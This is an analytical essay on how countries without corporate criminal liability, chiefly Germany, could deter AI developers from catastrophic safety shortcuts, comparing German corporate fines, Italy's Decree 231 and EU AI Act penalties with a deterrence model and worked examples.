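# Holding AI Developers Accountable Where Corporations Cannot Be Criminally Liable

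## Why some countries do not punish companies, and what deterrence requires

Corporate criminal liability lets a court convict a company, and not only its staff, of a crime. English and American judges developed it, and most industrialised countries now have some version of it. Germany is the best-known exception. A German court can imprison a manager for bribery or for poisoning a river, but it cannot convict the firm he works for. Instead, the firm pays a punitive fine under administrative law.

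The gap matters for artificial intelligence because companies build the most capable systems, and some ways of building, testing or guarding them could lead to mass death. A state that cannot convict a developer has other tools. Regulators can fine the company, victims can sue it, courts can penalise its executives personally, and a licensing authority can revoke its licence. Parliament can also abandon the rule against corporate criminal liability. Whether any of this would deter a developer from taking a dangerous shortcut depends partly on why the rule exists and on how far the substitutes for criminal liability have already moved towards criminal punishment.

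### The argument from guilt

The rule that a company cannot commit an offence is known by the Latin phrase *societas delinquere non potest*. Rupchev (2015), in *Comparative analysis of the Liability of Legal Persons*, a paper for the Council of Europe, called it the traditional concept in most jurisdictions. Böse (2011) traces the German version to 1870, when the drafters of the Penal Code limited criminal liability to natural persons (human beings) because their notion of personal guilt did not fit corporations.

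The argument against punishing companies starts from the idea that a criminal sentence expresses blame, which a tax or a parking charge does not. Blame requires guilt, meaning that the offender knew or should have known what he was doing and could have chosen otherwise. A company has no mind or will, so it can neither know nor choose, and the decisions attributed to it are made by particular people. On this view, a company is the wrong defendant in a criminal trial. Defenders of the maxim often add that a company feels nothing when it pays a fine, so the burden falls on shareholders and employees, most of whom had no part in the offence.

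The objection that punishing a company costs its shareholders money applies equally to administrative fines, which Germany imposes. German courts can also confiscate a company's assets under the Penal Code, as Böse points out. The maxim therefore protects the meaning of a conviction rather than shareholders' money, and its defenders rely heavily on the difference between blaming a company and merely making it pay.

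Countries that convict companies need a basis for attributing guilt to them. Weigend (2008), in *Societas delinquere non potest*, considered the two usual ones, transferring an officer's guilt to the company and finding fault with how the company organised itself, and found neither completely convincing in theory. Rupchev's objections are more practical. English courts traditionally treated the acts of a company's heads as the company's own, which works badly in large firms where many people contribute to a decision, as they probably would if a big AI developer decided to skip a safety test. American courts hold the company responsible for an offence by any employee who acts within the job and means to benefit the firm, so they can punish a company that did everything possible to prevent the offence. A test of organisational fault avoids both problems, but prosecutors must then prove a poor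 culture of prevention against a corporation that can always produce a code of conduct and training records.

Rupchev nonetheless thought the theoretical debate "artificial", given how many European countries with codified legal systems had introduced corporate criminal liability and used it successfully. He has a point about practice, but the theory is still weak. Zazzaro (2026) complains that European Union law attributes liability to companies without fully explaining what corporate fault is. Most countries have adopted corporate criminal liability without answering the German objection.

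### Which countries convict companies

Much of the pressure to introduce corporate liability came from a treaty on bribery. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich states, sponsored a 1997 convention that requires each party to make companies liable for bribing foreign officials. A state whose legal system does not hold companies criminally responsible may use other penalties, provided that they are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The OECD's *The Liability of Legal Persons for Foreign Bribery* (2016) surveyed the 41 parties as of July 2016. Twenty-seven had chosen criminal liability and 11 a non-criminal form. Before the convention, 16 had no established system of corporate liability, except perhaps in areas of administrative law such as tax and customs.

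EU legislation on corporate liability gives member states the same choice between criminal, administrative and civil regimes. *The EU's Fight Against Corporate Financial Crime* (Franssen, 2018) explains that this is because they still disagreed on whether convicting companies was acceptable in theory or workable in practice.

Lists of countries without corporate criminal liability are unreliable. In 2021, Lemasson's *Corporate Criminal Liability* named seven, based on a 2013 paper from the German parliament's research service: Germany, Bulgaria, Greece, Croatia, Latvia, Sweden and Slovakia. Croatia and Slovakia don't belong on the list, because they passed statutes on companies' responsibility for criminal offences in 2003 and 2016. The list also omits Italy, which calls its own regime administrative. Bulgaria and Greece have changed their laws since. The table gives each country's position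 and the year of the evidence.

| Group | Country | What a company faces | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corporate criminal liability | Germany | An administrative fine under section 30 of the Act on Regulatory Offences (OWiG) | 2026 |
| Quasi-criminal or administrative substitute | Italy | "Administrative" liability for listed crimes, since 2001 | 2026 |
| | Sweden | *Företagsbot*, a financial sanction for crimes in the course of business, since 1986 | 2025 |
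| | Latvia | "Coercive measures" under the criminal code, since 2005 | 2026 |
| | Bulgaria | Administrative sanctions, with a much stronger role for criminal courts since October 2025 | 2025 |
| | Greece | Fines from criminal courts for bribery, since February 2024 | 2026 |
| Liability for some crimes only | Brazil | Criminal liability for environmental crimes | 2016 |
| Full liability | Netherlands, France, Austria, United Kingdom, United States | Conviction for crimes in general | 2016 to 2026 |

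Germany is the clearest case. Section 30 OWiG, which provides for what German lawyers call the corporate fine, was still the main instrument against companies when KPMG (2026) described a government bill to amend it.

The substitutes are harder to classify because their names do not match how they work. Hedwall's *Corporate Liability in Sweden* states that a Swedish corporation cannot commit a criminal act, yet Legal 500, a directory of law firms, describes the *företagsbot* as a "special legal effect of a crime" that serves to punish. In 2026, Global Law Experts, another legal directory, still called liability under Italy's Legislative Decree 231/2001 administrative, although criminal courts decide the cases. Latvia puts its coercive measures in its criminal code. They apply when someone who represents the company, makes its decisions or controls it commits an offence for its benefit or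 because of inadequate supervision.

An entry in such a table can quickly go out of date, as Bulgaria shows. In February 2025, companies there faced only administrative and civil measures, according to the law firm Wolf Theiss (2025). The core of a reform took effect on 31 October 2025, though the liability is still formally administrative. Prosecutors and courts must now bring the company into criminal proceedings where its liability is in question, and they no longer need to convict an individual first (Wolf Theiss, *Bulgaria to introduce quasi-criminal corporate liability for legal entities*, 2025). The old link to an individual's trial was the main reason the Bulgarian regime disappointed in its first ten years, according to the OECD's *Promoting Integrity through the Reform of the Administrative Penalty System of Bulgaria*.

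Greece could also be grouped with Brazil. Anagnostopoulos and Tsagkalidis (2025) wrote in *Anti-Corruption 2025* that Greek law in principle holds only individuals criminally liable, but Law 5090/2024 made an exception for bribery, with fines from €50,000 to €10 million or twice the company's annual profit. Chambers' *GREECE* calls this a "hybrid form" of corporate criminal liability. Chambers' later guide, *Anti-Corruption 2026* (2026), omits the word "hybrid".

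A country's place in the table is also a poor guide to how often it acts. Poland has a corporate criminal liability law, but the conditions for using it are so hard to meet that it has limited reach in practice, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *How will the new EU Anti Corruption Directive change anti-corruption enforcement?*. Latvia has a similar problem with its coercive measures, which are not classed as criminal. Jansons (2026), in *Theoretical and Practical Problems of Criminal Law Regulation*, found few proceedings for these measures after two decades, and international monitors had made the same complaint in 2018 and 2025. In the United Kingdom, by contrast, organisations face a broader and more realistic risk of prosecution from 29 June 2026, according to Chambers (2026).

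### Criminal, administrative and civil sanctions

In a criminal case, a prosecutor brings a charge and a court decides it. English-speaking countries require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and German law requires the judge to be fully convinced. A guilty verdict gives the company a criminal record and publicly marks it as a wrongdoer. In many countries, it can also bar the company from government contracts.

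An agency usually investigates and imposes an administrative sanction itself, and the company can then challenge it in court. Proof requirements vary by country and statute. The German corporate fine is closer to criminal justice than its name suggests, since the authorities impose it under rules of criminal procedure, and the prosecutor normally handles both the fine and the criminal case when a manager's crime is the starting point. One practical difference is that German prosecutors have a duty to pursue crimes, at least on paper, whereas Lemasson notes that they may choose whether to pursue a regulatory offence.

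A civil case starts when a victim sues. English and American courts ask whether the claim is more likely true than not, while German civil judges must be more firmly convinced. If the claimant wins, the company pays compensation based on the size of the loss, but it is not convicted of a crime. A company that took a terrible risk without causing harm usually owes nothing under civil law, because nobody has a loss to claim for.

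Governments are sometimes tempted to use non-criminal measures because cases are easier to prove. The OECD's *Strengthening the framework of corruption offences and its enforcement* describes a change in Sweden, where since November 2024 courts have had to confiscate property when it is "clearly more provable than not" that it derives from crime, without the state having to show that a person committed any specific offence. Under the Engel criteria, however, judges at the European Court of Human Rights look past the national label to the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. Franssen stresses that a regime a state calls administrative may therefore still be criminal in substance. Fines large enough to trouble a leading AI developer would very probably meet that test, and the company could then claim the presumption of innocence and the other safeguards of a criminal defendant.

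States can also impose many of the same sanctions on a company whether or not they call its liability criminal. Recent EU directives let states exclude a company from public aid, ban it from commercial activity, put it under judicial supervision, close its premises or wind it up, and Franssen notes that states may do so with or without criminal liability. Bulgarian courts can now bar a company from public procurement for up to three years and have the judgment published, both as administrative measures. A conviction still adds stigma and a criminal record, but whether those change a company's behaviour is an empirical question.

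### Which AI practices count as catastrophic

Catastrophic AI development practices are ways of building, testing, securing or using advanced AI that create a risk of mass death or comparable damage. Examples include skipping a test of whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, releasing a model that has failed such a test, and guarding a model's files so carelessly that a criminal group could steal them. The term also covers hiding a dangerous result from the regulator and running powerful AI agents inside the developer's own business with no working way to monitor or stop them.

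The definition depends on the risk a practice creates, whether or not harm follows. A developer that skips the weapons test has engaged in a catastrophic practice even if the model is harmless, just as a drunk driver who gets home safely has still driven drunk. The definition excludes many real harms, such as biased hiring software, copyright infringement and ordinary privacy breaches. The nearest category in EU law is the AI Act's class of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These are the most capable models, and their providers must assess and reduce large-scale risks. But the class is based on the model, and a developer can handle a model in it safely or recklessly.

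### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). People offend, in his model, when they expect more from the offence than from anything else they could do with their time and resources. For a company that cares only about money the model shrinks to one line. The threat of a sanction deters a violation when

p × F > b

Here b is what the company gains from the violation, p is the chance that the authorities catch and sanction it, and F is the size of the sanction. The product p × F is the expected penalty.

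Suppose a developer has a yearly turnover of €20 billion and assets of €50 billion, and the law requires a safety test before it releases a new model. Skipping the test saves money and gets the model to market earlier, which together are worth €300 million to the developer. To deter this, a sanction with a one in two chance of being imposed must exceed €600 million, or 3 per cent of turnover. If the chance is one in ten, the sanction must exceed €3 billion. If it is one in a hundred, the sanction must exceed €30 billion, or a year and a half of turnover.

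Many systems also take away the profit from the violation, a step lawyers call disgorgement. Disgorgement alone never deters a company that has any chance of escaping. If the authorities recover the €300 million whenever they catch the developer, but catch it only one time in ten, the developer keeps the money the other nine times. The condition becomes p × (b + F) > b, where F is now the punishment on top of disgorgement. At one in ten, that punishment must still exceed €2.7 billion.

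Because the formula does not include harm, the expected penalty for skipping the test only has to exceed €300 million, not match the millions of deaths that might follow. This makes deterrence far easier, but only if the sanction applies to the skipped test itself. If the developer pays only after a disaster, p must include the chance that the disaster happens. If that chance is one in a thousand, F must exceed €300 billion, six times everything the developer owns. The threat would be too weak to deter the company because it could not pay, which economists call the judgment-proof problem.

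The formula leaves out several things that affect a company's decision. Deterrence depends on the company's own estimate of the chance of a sanction, which may be far from the true chance. Delay also weakens deterrence. At an annual discount rate of 8 per cent, a fine paid six years after the violation has to be about 59 per cent larger to have the same present value as an immediate one. F should include lost customers and contracts as well as the payment to the state. Finally, a company's decisions are made by individuals whose interests may differ from those of its shareholders. An executive whose bonus depends on the release date may gain from skipping the test even when the shareholders stand to lose.

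A sanction can deter the firm that receives it, which criminologists call specific deterrence, or other firms that see it imposed, which they call general deterrence. Both are useful for most corporate offences, since a polluter that has been sanctioned once may behave better afterwards. But a catastrophe may leave no opportunity to improve. Penalties have to influence developers before they cause harm, so authorities must detect and sanction violations of safety rules while the damage is still only a risk.

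## The case for administrative fines on the company

German prosecutors have taken hundreds of millions of euros from companies that cannot be convicted of crimes under German law. People who think these payments are enough argue that a firm has the same financial reason to avoid them whatever lawyers call them. Ransiek defended this view in *Criminal Sanctions against Corporations?* in 2015, when the state of North Rhine-Westphalia was promoting a model criminal code for companies.

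### Why the label might not matter

In Ransiek's account, a fine works by changing what happens inside the company. The firm sets up controls because they cost less than fines. He concedes that some managers will misjudge the risk, but argues that criminal law has the same weakness, since people still commit crimes. Deterrence depends on the size of the fine and the probability that the authorities will impose it. In his example, if a company has a 30 per cent chance of paying a fine of 1,000, a rational manager acting for it will not break the law for a gain of 300 or less. This is the condition p × F > b, which does not depend on whether the fine is criminal.

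Supporters of the model code thought a criminal sentence had a force of its own because a judge declares the offender guilty. They said an administrative fine is what people get for bad parking. Ransiek replied that this confuses the kind of sanction with its usual size. In December 2013 the European Commission imposed administrative fines totaling €1.71 billion on a group of banks for manipulating interest rates, while the German Penal Code's ordinary maximum fine for a single crime is €10.8 million.

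Ransiek also asked whom the criminal label was supposed to deter. If the expected fine exceeds the gain and a manager offends anyway, he is either irrational or trying to hurt the firm. Ransiek doubts that an irrational manager would be deterred by calling the fine criminal, and a saboteur needs a personal penalty. This argument overlooks the manager who acts rationally to protect his own career, and who may mind being at the centre of a criminal trial more than a fine that the shareholders pay.

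Ransiek draws on private law to argue that it is fair to make a company pay without personal guilt. In 1915 Germany's highest court held a salt manufacturer liable for splinters of glass in its product, although the victim could not prove how they got there. Few people object to that. If the law gives companies the right to make a profit, he argues, it can also give them duties and enforce those duties with fines. But the company should pay only if reasonable precautions would have prevented the violation, since no threat can induce a precaution that does not exist. It ought not to matter which employee should have taken the precaution. That would suit AI development, where a dozen people may be involved in a decision to release a model.

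The Bundesrat, the upper house of the German parliament, made a similar argument about environmental law in a June 2026 statement, which the federal government published with its reply (Bundesregierung, 2026). It argued that for less serious breaches, fines are often more effective and more practical than the threat of prison, and that they spare people the heavy consequences of a conviction. But it wanted to keep criminal law for grave violations, and knowingly releasing a model able to help someone build a biological weapon would be among the gravest.

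Ransiek supports fines only if they are large enough. His best examples come from EU competition law, where the Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its yearly turnover. Germany's own corporate fine follows different rules.

### How Germany fines a company

Under section 30 OWiG, the authorities can fine a company for an offence committed by someone in a leading position, such as a board member, a senior authorised signatory or another person responsible for running or supervising the business. The offence can be a crime or a regulatory offence, which is a lesser violation that carries only an administrative fine. It must have breached a duty of the company, or have enriched the company or been meant to. The authorities can fine the company even if they do not prosecute that person.

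Suppose the chief executive of an AI developer commits fraud by telling customers that a model passed a safety test it failed. Section 30 applies because she is a leading person, fraud is a crime, and the company gains from it. If a team leader three levels down deceives the customers without telling anyone above him, he is probably not a leading person, in which case section 30 alone would not allow a fine on the company.

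Prosecutors then turn to section 130. Under it, those who run a business commit a regulatory offence if they deliberately or carelessly neglect supervision and an employee then commits a punishable breach of the company's duties that proper supervision would have prevented or made much harder. Because board members are leading persons, the company can be fined under section 30 for their failure to supervise. Companies too big for their directors to know everything are mostly fined this way.

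The punitive part of the fine is capped at €10 million if the leading person committed a deliberate crime and €5 million if the crime was negligent. For a regulatory offence, the cap is whatever the law provides for that offence. If a manager fails to supervise an employee who commits a crime, the manager can be fined up to €1 million and the company up to €10 million. Both limits are halved if the failure was careless rather than deliberate.

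Under section 17 OWiG, a fine should exceed the economic benefit of the offence, and the authority may go beyond the statutory maximum to achieve this. It can therefore recover the company's whole gain, however large (disgorgement), but the punitive part of the fine is still subject to a low cap.

Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that made them appear cleaner in official tests than on the road. In June 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig imposed a €1 billion sanction on the company for negligent supervision. Of this, €5 million was punishment, the most the law allowed, and €995 million was disgorgement, according to Albrecht vom Kolke, Good and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Set to Quadruple Maximum Corporate Fines and Codify Statutory Sentencing Criteria*. Volkswagen's turnover in 2017 was about €231 billion, so the €5 million equaled roughly eleven minutes of turnover.

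Other companies' fines have followed the same pattern as Volkswagen's. Audi paid €800 million four months later, again with only €5 million as punishment. When Siemens settled a bribery case in Munich in 2008, only €250,000 of the €395 million was punitive. Albrecht vom Kolke and colleagues call the practice a workaround and write that settling the disgorged amount has often resembled a negotiation between prosecutors and the company's lawyers.

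By the prosecutors' own figures, the German proceedings left Volkswagen €5 million worse off than if it had never cheated. The €1 billion total, which a defender of the system could cite, was almost all disgorgement, and disgorgement only returns the gain. Volkswagen lost far more elsewhere, above all in the United States. But a car maker that expected to face only German prosecutors, and thought it had a real chance of escaping them, would have found cheating worthwhile.

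### The 2026 reform bill

The bill that KPMG described would quadruple these ceilings, to €40 million for a deliberate crime and €20 million for a negligent one. The Bundesregierung sent the bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafrechts* (2026), to parliament on 26 May. An EU directive on environmental crime prompted it, but the new ceilings would apply to every crime for which a company can be fined.

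The bill also contains the first general list of factors for setting the fine. They include the gravity of the offence, the company's previous violations, its size and earnings, its efforts to uncover what happened, and the precautions it took before and after. An AI developer that ran a serious safety programme and reported its own failure could expect a lower fine. A programme that existed only on paper might raise the fine, and SZA's *Reform of Corporate Fines* (2026) notes that the government's explanation of the bill expressly rules out credit for "paper compliance".

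The ceilings remain fixed sums. For the most serious environmental crimes, the directive let member states set the maximum fine at either at least 5 per cent of worldwide turnover or at least €40 million. Germany chose €40 million. Petzsche and Bohn (2026), in *Das Reformgesetz zum Umweltstrafrecht*, accept that EU law permits either option and that the choice is political, but they count Germany's choice among the bill's missed opportunities. The two options give the same ceiling for a company with a turnover of €800 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 5 per cent would be €1 billion, which is 25 times Germany's ceiling.

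The government's stated reasons for a fixed €40 million ceiling support a turnover-based one at least as well. Albrecht vom Kolke and colleagues report that it wanted to avoid inconsistency with other laws, since some financial-market rules already allow fines of €20 million for a negligent regulatory offence, and others have turnover-based ceilings that go much higher. A fixed €40 million narrows that gap for small companies but leaves it large for big ones. However, DIHK, the association of German chambers of industry and commerce, had already objected to the fourfold increase in the ministry's earlier draft, and Rettenmaier (2026), an expert witness at the parliamentary hearing in July, also criticised the higher ceilings.

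The bill changes section 30's maximum fine for crimes but does not amend section 130, so the separate ceiling for neglected supervision appears to remain unchanged. If so, a second Volkswagen case brought on the same basis as the first would again end with a punishment of €5 million.

Companies also cannot escape a fine simply by merging or splitting up. Under both the bill and the present law, the authorities can fine the legal successor, up to the value of the assets it took over. The provision covers mergers and divisions in which the old company's rights and debts transfer as a whole. It does not mention ordinary asset sales, and a failing AI developer might well sell its models and computers that way.

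The bill had its first reading on 11 June and a committee hearing on 6 July. Albrecht vom Kolke and colleagues had expected parliament to adopt it before the summer recess, but SZA reported on 31 August 2026 that it was not yet law and that its final content and starting date were undecided. Until it takes effect, the ceilings of €10 million and €5 million apply.

### Italy's Decree 231

Italy has kept the administrative label but has a more extensive system. Legislative Decree 231 of 2001 makes a company liable when a manager or a subordinate commits one of a list of crimes in its interest or to its advantage. The ordinary fine is small, normally at most about €1.5 million. The judge sets between 100 and 1,000 units based on the gravity of the case and values each unit at between about €258 and €1,549 based on the company's means. The fine can be higher when there are several offences.

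The Italian system relies mainly on measures other than fines. Courts can suspend a company's licences, bar it from public contracts or stop it from carrying on the business concerned, and they confiscate the profit. A company has a defence if, before the offence, it adopted and effectively applied a suitable programme for preventing such crimes, overseen by an independent body. This is close to Ransiek's view that a firm should answer only for what reasonable precautions would have prevented. The defence gives a developer a reason to build its safety programme in advance, whereas German law treats such programmes as grounds for reducing the fine.

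Neither system does much about AI unless there is an underlying offence. Italy has recognised this gap. Its AI statute of September 2025 instructed the government to draft an offence of failing to take safety measures in producing AI systems, where the failure puts life or public safety in concrete danger, and to clarify when companies are liable.

### Fines under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can directly fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had this power since 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began to apply. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

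Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour, and document the evaluations. They must also report serious incidents and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. The €20 billion developer in the example would therefore break the law by skipping the weapons test, even if nobody ever misused the model. The Commission has to show that the provider acted deliberately or negligently, but it does not have to find a guilty manager first.

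The Commission's powers to demand information directly affect how likely a company is to be caught. It can require a provider to hand over documents, and if those are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the source code where necessary. It can punish providers that refuse access or supply incorrect or misleading information. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also commit to sending the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks by the time of release, so officials should be able to see from the report if a test is missing.

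A weakness of this arrangement is that the maximum fine for lying to the Commission is 3 per cent, the same as for the violation the lie conceals. Unless the Commission is prepared to punish the lie and the violation separately and heavily, a developer that has already skipped the test may calculate that a false report would reduce its chance of being caught enough to outweigh any increase in the eventual fine.

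The Act also covers less than the list of catastrophic practices. It applies to models placed on the EU market, and lawyers dispute how far it covers models that developers use only internally, as some of the most powerful agents may be. Besides fining providers, the Commission can order them to withdraw a model, which is closer to revoking a licence.

Only the Commission enforces these duties for general-purpose models, so German procedure hardly matters there, but it does matter for the many EU rules that national authorities enforce. A dispute about a Berlin landlord has changed the law for those rules. In 2019 Berlin's data protection authority fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' personal data longer than necessary. The regional court stopped the case because the authority had not tied the violation to a particular leading person, as the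 court thought section 30 required.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that an authority can fine a company directly under the General Data Protection Regulation, and that member states may not require it to attribute the violation to an identified individual first. The company must have acted intentionally or negligently, but its management need not have taken part in the violation or known about it. The court also tied the maximum fine to the turnover of the whole economic group, not just the subsidiary that broke the rules.

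In *Deutsche Wohnen*, the court interpreted one regulation and did not strike down section 30. To fine a company for violating purely German law, the authorities still need an offence by a leading person. Yet under the ruling, a large field of regulation now follows Ransiek's preferred model, in which the company is liable as a unit. The ruling would presumably guide courts if Germany tried to apply section 30's conditions to fines that national authorities impose under the AI Act.

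### What the developer would pay

The developer from the earlier example has a turnover of €20 billion and stands to gain €300 million from skipping the test. An AI Act fine can reach €600 million. In the German route, prosecutors could take back the €300 million and add a punishment of up to €10 million now, or up to €40 million under the bill. The table shows how likely each sanction must be to deter the developer, assuming that the authorities always impose the maximum. Its last row combines disgorgement with the 5 per cent ceiling that the German government chose not to adopt.

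| Sanction | Most the developer would pay | Chance of a sanction needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Section 30, present ceiling | €310 million | about 97% |
| Section 30, ceiling in the bill | €340 million | about 88% |
| AI Act, 3 per cent of turnover | €600 million | 50% |
| Section 30 with a 5 per cent ceiling | €1.3 billion | about 23% |

No authority catches 97 per cent of offenders, or even 88 per cent. Quadrupling the ceiling makes almost no difference here, because nearly all the money the developer would pay is its own gain being returned. The AI Act fine is much better, but a one in two chance of catching the offender is still a demanding standard when the violation is a failure to do something in a private laboratory.

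The German figures are generous because they assume that prosecutors know the gain exactly. Disgorgement after bribery can start from a contract price, but the gain from releasing a model three months early depends on what customers and rivals would otherwise have done, and the developer knows far more about that than any prosecutor. If prosecutors estimate the gain at less than €290 million, the total the developer must pay falls below its actual gain of €300 million, and it comes out ahead even when it is certain to be caught. Under the bill, the estimate could fall to €260 million before the developer came out ahead.

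The AI Act figure assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum fine without delay. If the Commission set the fine at half the maximum, the developer would pay €300 million and have nothing to lose by committing the violation. If the €600 million fine came five years after the violation, its present value when the developer makes its decision would be about €408 million, at the 8 per cent discount rate used earlier. The chance of a sanction would then have to be above 73 per cent to deter the violation.

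Turnover is also a poor measure of a young AI company, because investors may value a developer at tens of billions of euros when it has hardly begun to sell anything. With sales of €200 million, 3 per cent would be €6 million, so the €15 million alternative sets the limit. If such a firm could gain €300 million by reaching the market first, even the certainty of a maximum fine would not deter it. The same ceiling that is tolerable for an established technology group is close to irrelevant for a new rival trying to overtake it, and the new rival may be more tempted to cut corners.

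The larger problem with all the German calculations is that skipping the test may not be an offence in German law. Germany punishes some dangerous conduct even if it harms no one. For example, releasing ionising radiation in breach of administrative duties is a crime if the release could kill someone. But parliament has written no comparable rule for dangerous AI models. German prosecutors also cannot treat a breach of the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models as a regulatory offence, because the Act reserves enforcement of those duties to the Commission.

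If skipping the test is not an offence, section 30 does not apply, because a leading person has committed no offence and no one has failed to prevent one through supervision. The authorities cannot take the profit either, so the expected penalty is zero under both the present ceiling and the bill. The developer may commit other offences, such as deceiving customers about the test, and section 30 could then apply. But a developer that skips the test and makes no claims about it faces no prosecution in Germany until somebody is killed, when negligent homicide becomes a possibility. If the chance of a disaster is one in a thousand, a payment of €320 million, which is the disgorged gain plus the bill's maximum for negligence, adds €320,000 to the expected cost of skipping the test.

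The choice of fine matters less than the rule it enforces. If a legislature wanted the German system to deter developers from skipping the test, it would have to make skipping the test an offence before debating the maximum fine.

### Safeguards and the decision not to act

Even a large enough fine faces two objections. The one companies raise most often is that the same agency investigates, accuses and decides, without the protections of a criminal trial. They argue that the state should have to prove its case to a judge if it wants to take hundreds of millions of euros from somebody.

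European human rights law has gone a long way toward meeting this concern. In *Öztürk* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights applied the Engel criteria, named after a 1976 case about disciplinary penalties for Dutch soldiers, to a German administrative fine of 60 marks for careless driving. It held that the fine was criminal for the purposes of the right to a fair trial.

In *Menarini* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights held that an agency may impose a fine that is criminal in nature if the company can then go to a court with full power to re-examine the facts and the law and to change the amount. The Italian competition authority had fined a maker of diabetes tests €6 million for fixing prices. The court agreed that the fine was criminal in nature, given its size and its purpose of punishing and deterring, but found no violation of the right to a fair trial. One judge dissented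 because he thought the Italian courts had not really re-examined the case.

Under the AI Act, the Commission must present its preliminary findings and hear the provider before it imposes a fine, and the EU Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount. In Germany, a company that objects to a corporate fine gets a hearing before an ordinary criminal court. The objection that administrative fines lack safeguards is therefore more a reason to insist on proper judicial review, which already exists, than to prefer convictions.

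Ransiek argues that a non-criminal fine on a company can do everything a criminal fine does, and he counts it as an advantage that a company facing a non-criminal sanction has no privilege against self-incrimination. These claims are in tension, because the more a fine resembles a criminal punishment, the stronger the company's claim to a criminal defendant's rights. EU law has settled on a compromise. In *Orkem* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission can make a company hand over documents and answer factual questions in a competition case, but cannot make it admit to the violation. If the court treats the AI Act the same way, a developer will have to surrender its test records, which are the evidence that matters for catching a skipped test, but will not have to explain why they are incomplete.

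Full review takes time. The European Commission fined the chip maker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009, and the litigation ended only in 2024, with the fine annulled. A developer with good lawyers will therefore give less weight to the maximum fine.

The other objection comes from people who want tougher enforcement. Section 47 OWiG lets the authorities choose not to pursue a regulatory offence, and this discretion extends to the corporate fine. A company may therefore escape because an office is short of staff or unwilling to take on a large employer, rather than because the evidence is weak. That lowers p in the formula without anyone having to defend a change in the law.

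Defenders of the fine can answer that the duty to prosecute crimes is not absolute, since German prosecutors can drop minor cases and end more serious ones in return for a payment. Environmental crimes have been subject to the duty all along, yet Petzsche and Bohn find so few recorded cases in Germany that they suspect a failure of enforcement, though other German scholars deny that there is one. An authority with the discretion to show leniency can also reward a company for reporting its own violation, and with AI developers that may be the only way some violations are ever discovered.

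Still, the objection has more force against AI developers than against polluters. If prosecutors overlook some of Germany's thousands of industrial plants, the others still face a risk, but the country has so few developers of advanced AI that a single decision not to pursue the leading one could remove the threat for the whole industry. A government that regards the firm as a national asset would have good reason to want that decision. Placing enforcement with the Commission makes this less likely, but the Commission has discretion too, and it would face a different kind of pressure because most of the companies it would have to fine are American. A bill for a German Corporate Sanctions Act, which failed in the parliament that ended in 2021, would have required prosecutors to investigate companies rather than leaving the choice to them.

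## The case for making companies criminally liable after all

Compulsory investigation matters because German prosecutors use their discretion unevenly. Kubiciel (2016), a professor of criminal law whose group surveyed prosecution offices, reported in *Public consultation on liability of legal persons* that 19 of 48 offices had not investigated a single company since 2011. Offices in Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg seemed to apply the law, while one federal state had no cases. He blamed a vague dislike of the law among prosecutors and the lack of any tradition of investigating companies. An AI developer headquartered in a district that doesn't investigate companies would face almost no chance of a sanction, whatever the maximum fine.

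If companies could be held criminally liable, prosecutors would have a duty to pursue them for crimes. Supporters also expect several other benefits that bigger fines would not bring.

### What a conviction would add

A conviction condemns the company in public. Friedman (2000), in *In Defense of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argues that this is a purpose of criminal law separate from deterrence. Under the "expressive" theory of retribution, which he applies to companies, the community punishes to declare that the conduct was wrong. He thinks companies can be condemned this way because they have public identities and express moral judgments distinct from those of their owners, managers and employees. He concludes that civil liability cannot serve this purpose. A developer that pays €600 million for skipping a weapons test can treat the payment as the price of an early release, but it is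 harder to treat a conviction that way.

Friedman's argument does not depend on condemnation deterring anyone. This makes it hard to refute, but also of limited use to a legislature trying to prevent a disaster.

Kubiciel's arguments are more practical. Criminal trials in Germany are public, but prosecutors fine companies in closed proceedings, and a hearing follows only if the company objects. Volkswagen accepted its €1 billion sanction, so the company did not go to trial. German administrative fines cover only conduct on German territory, whereas criminal law can apply to a country's nationals abroad. That could matter if a German developer trained and tested its models through a foreign subsidiary. Most treaties on legal assistance deal with criminal cases, so a prosecutor who needs test records from a server in another country can get them more easily if the case is criminal.

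Making companies criminally liable would expand investigative powers less than it might seem. The Act on Regulatory Offences rules out some measures that criminal procedure allows, such as intercepting communications. But most large corporate fines stem from a manager's suspected crime, and prosecutors can already use their full powers against the manager. A company facing a criminal charge would also have a stronger claim to a defendant's rights. Prosecutors could search its offices for test records but probably could not order it to hand them over, which the European Commission can do.

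Court-supervised reform is a better argument for criminal liability. According to Kubiciel, the most efficient sanction besides fines is to make a company change its internal controls under a monitor's supervision. He rates exclusion from public contracts among the least effective, because it does not reform the company and may make reform harder. A fine does not make a careless AI laboratory more careful, but a court could order it to rebuild its testing and have outside experts check the result. German regulatory law does not let prosecutors end a case on condition that the company makes such changes.

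### The draft Corporate Sanctions Act of 2020

Germany came close to adopting most of this. In 2018 the governing coalition of conservatives (CDU/CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD) agreed to reform the sanctions on companies. Kubiciel, Weigend and two colleagues had already written a model statute in Cologne, and it influenced the coalition's plans. In 2008 Weigend had found the theories of corporate guilt unconvincing. The cabinet adopted the draft *Verbandssanktionengesetz* in June 2020, four days after the consultation on it closed.

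According to *Verbandssanktionengesetz* (Allahverdiyev and Othman, 2022), the bill's conditions for liability would have been close to those of sections 30 and 130. If a company's whole corporate group had an average worldwide turnover above €100 million over three years, the maximum fine for a deliberate crime would have been 10 per cent of that average. A court could instead have issued a warning and held the fine in reserve, usually for up to five years, on condition that the company compensated victims or improved its precautions. If many people had suffered loss, the court could have published the decision.

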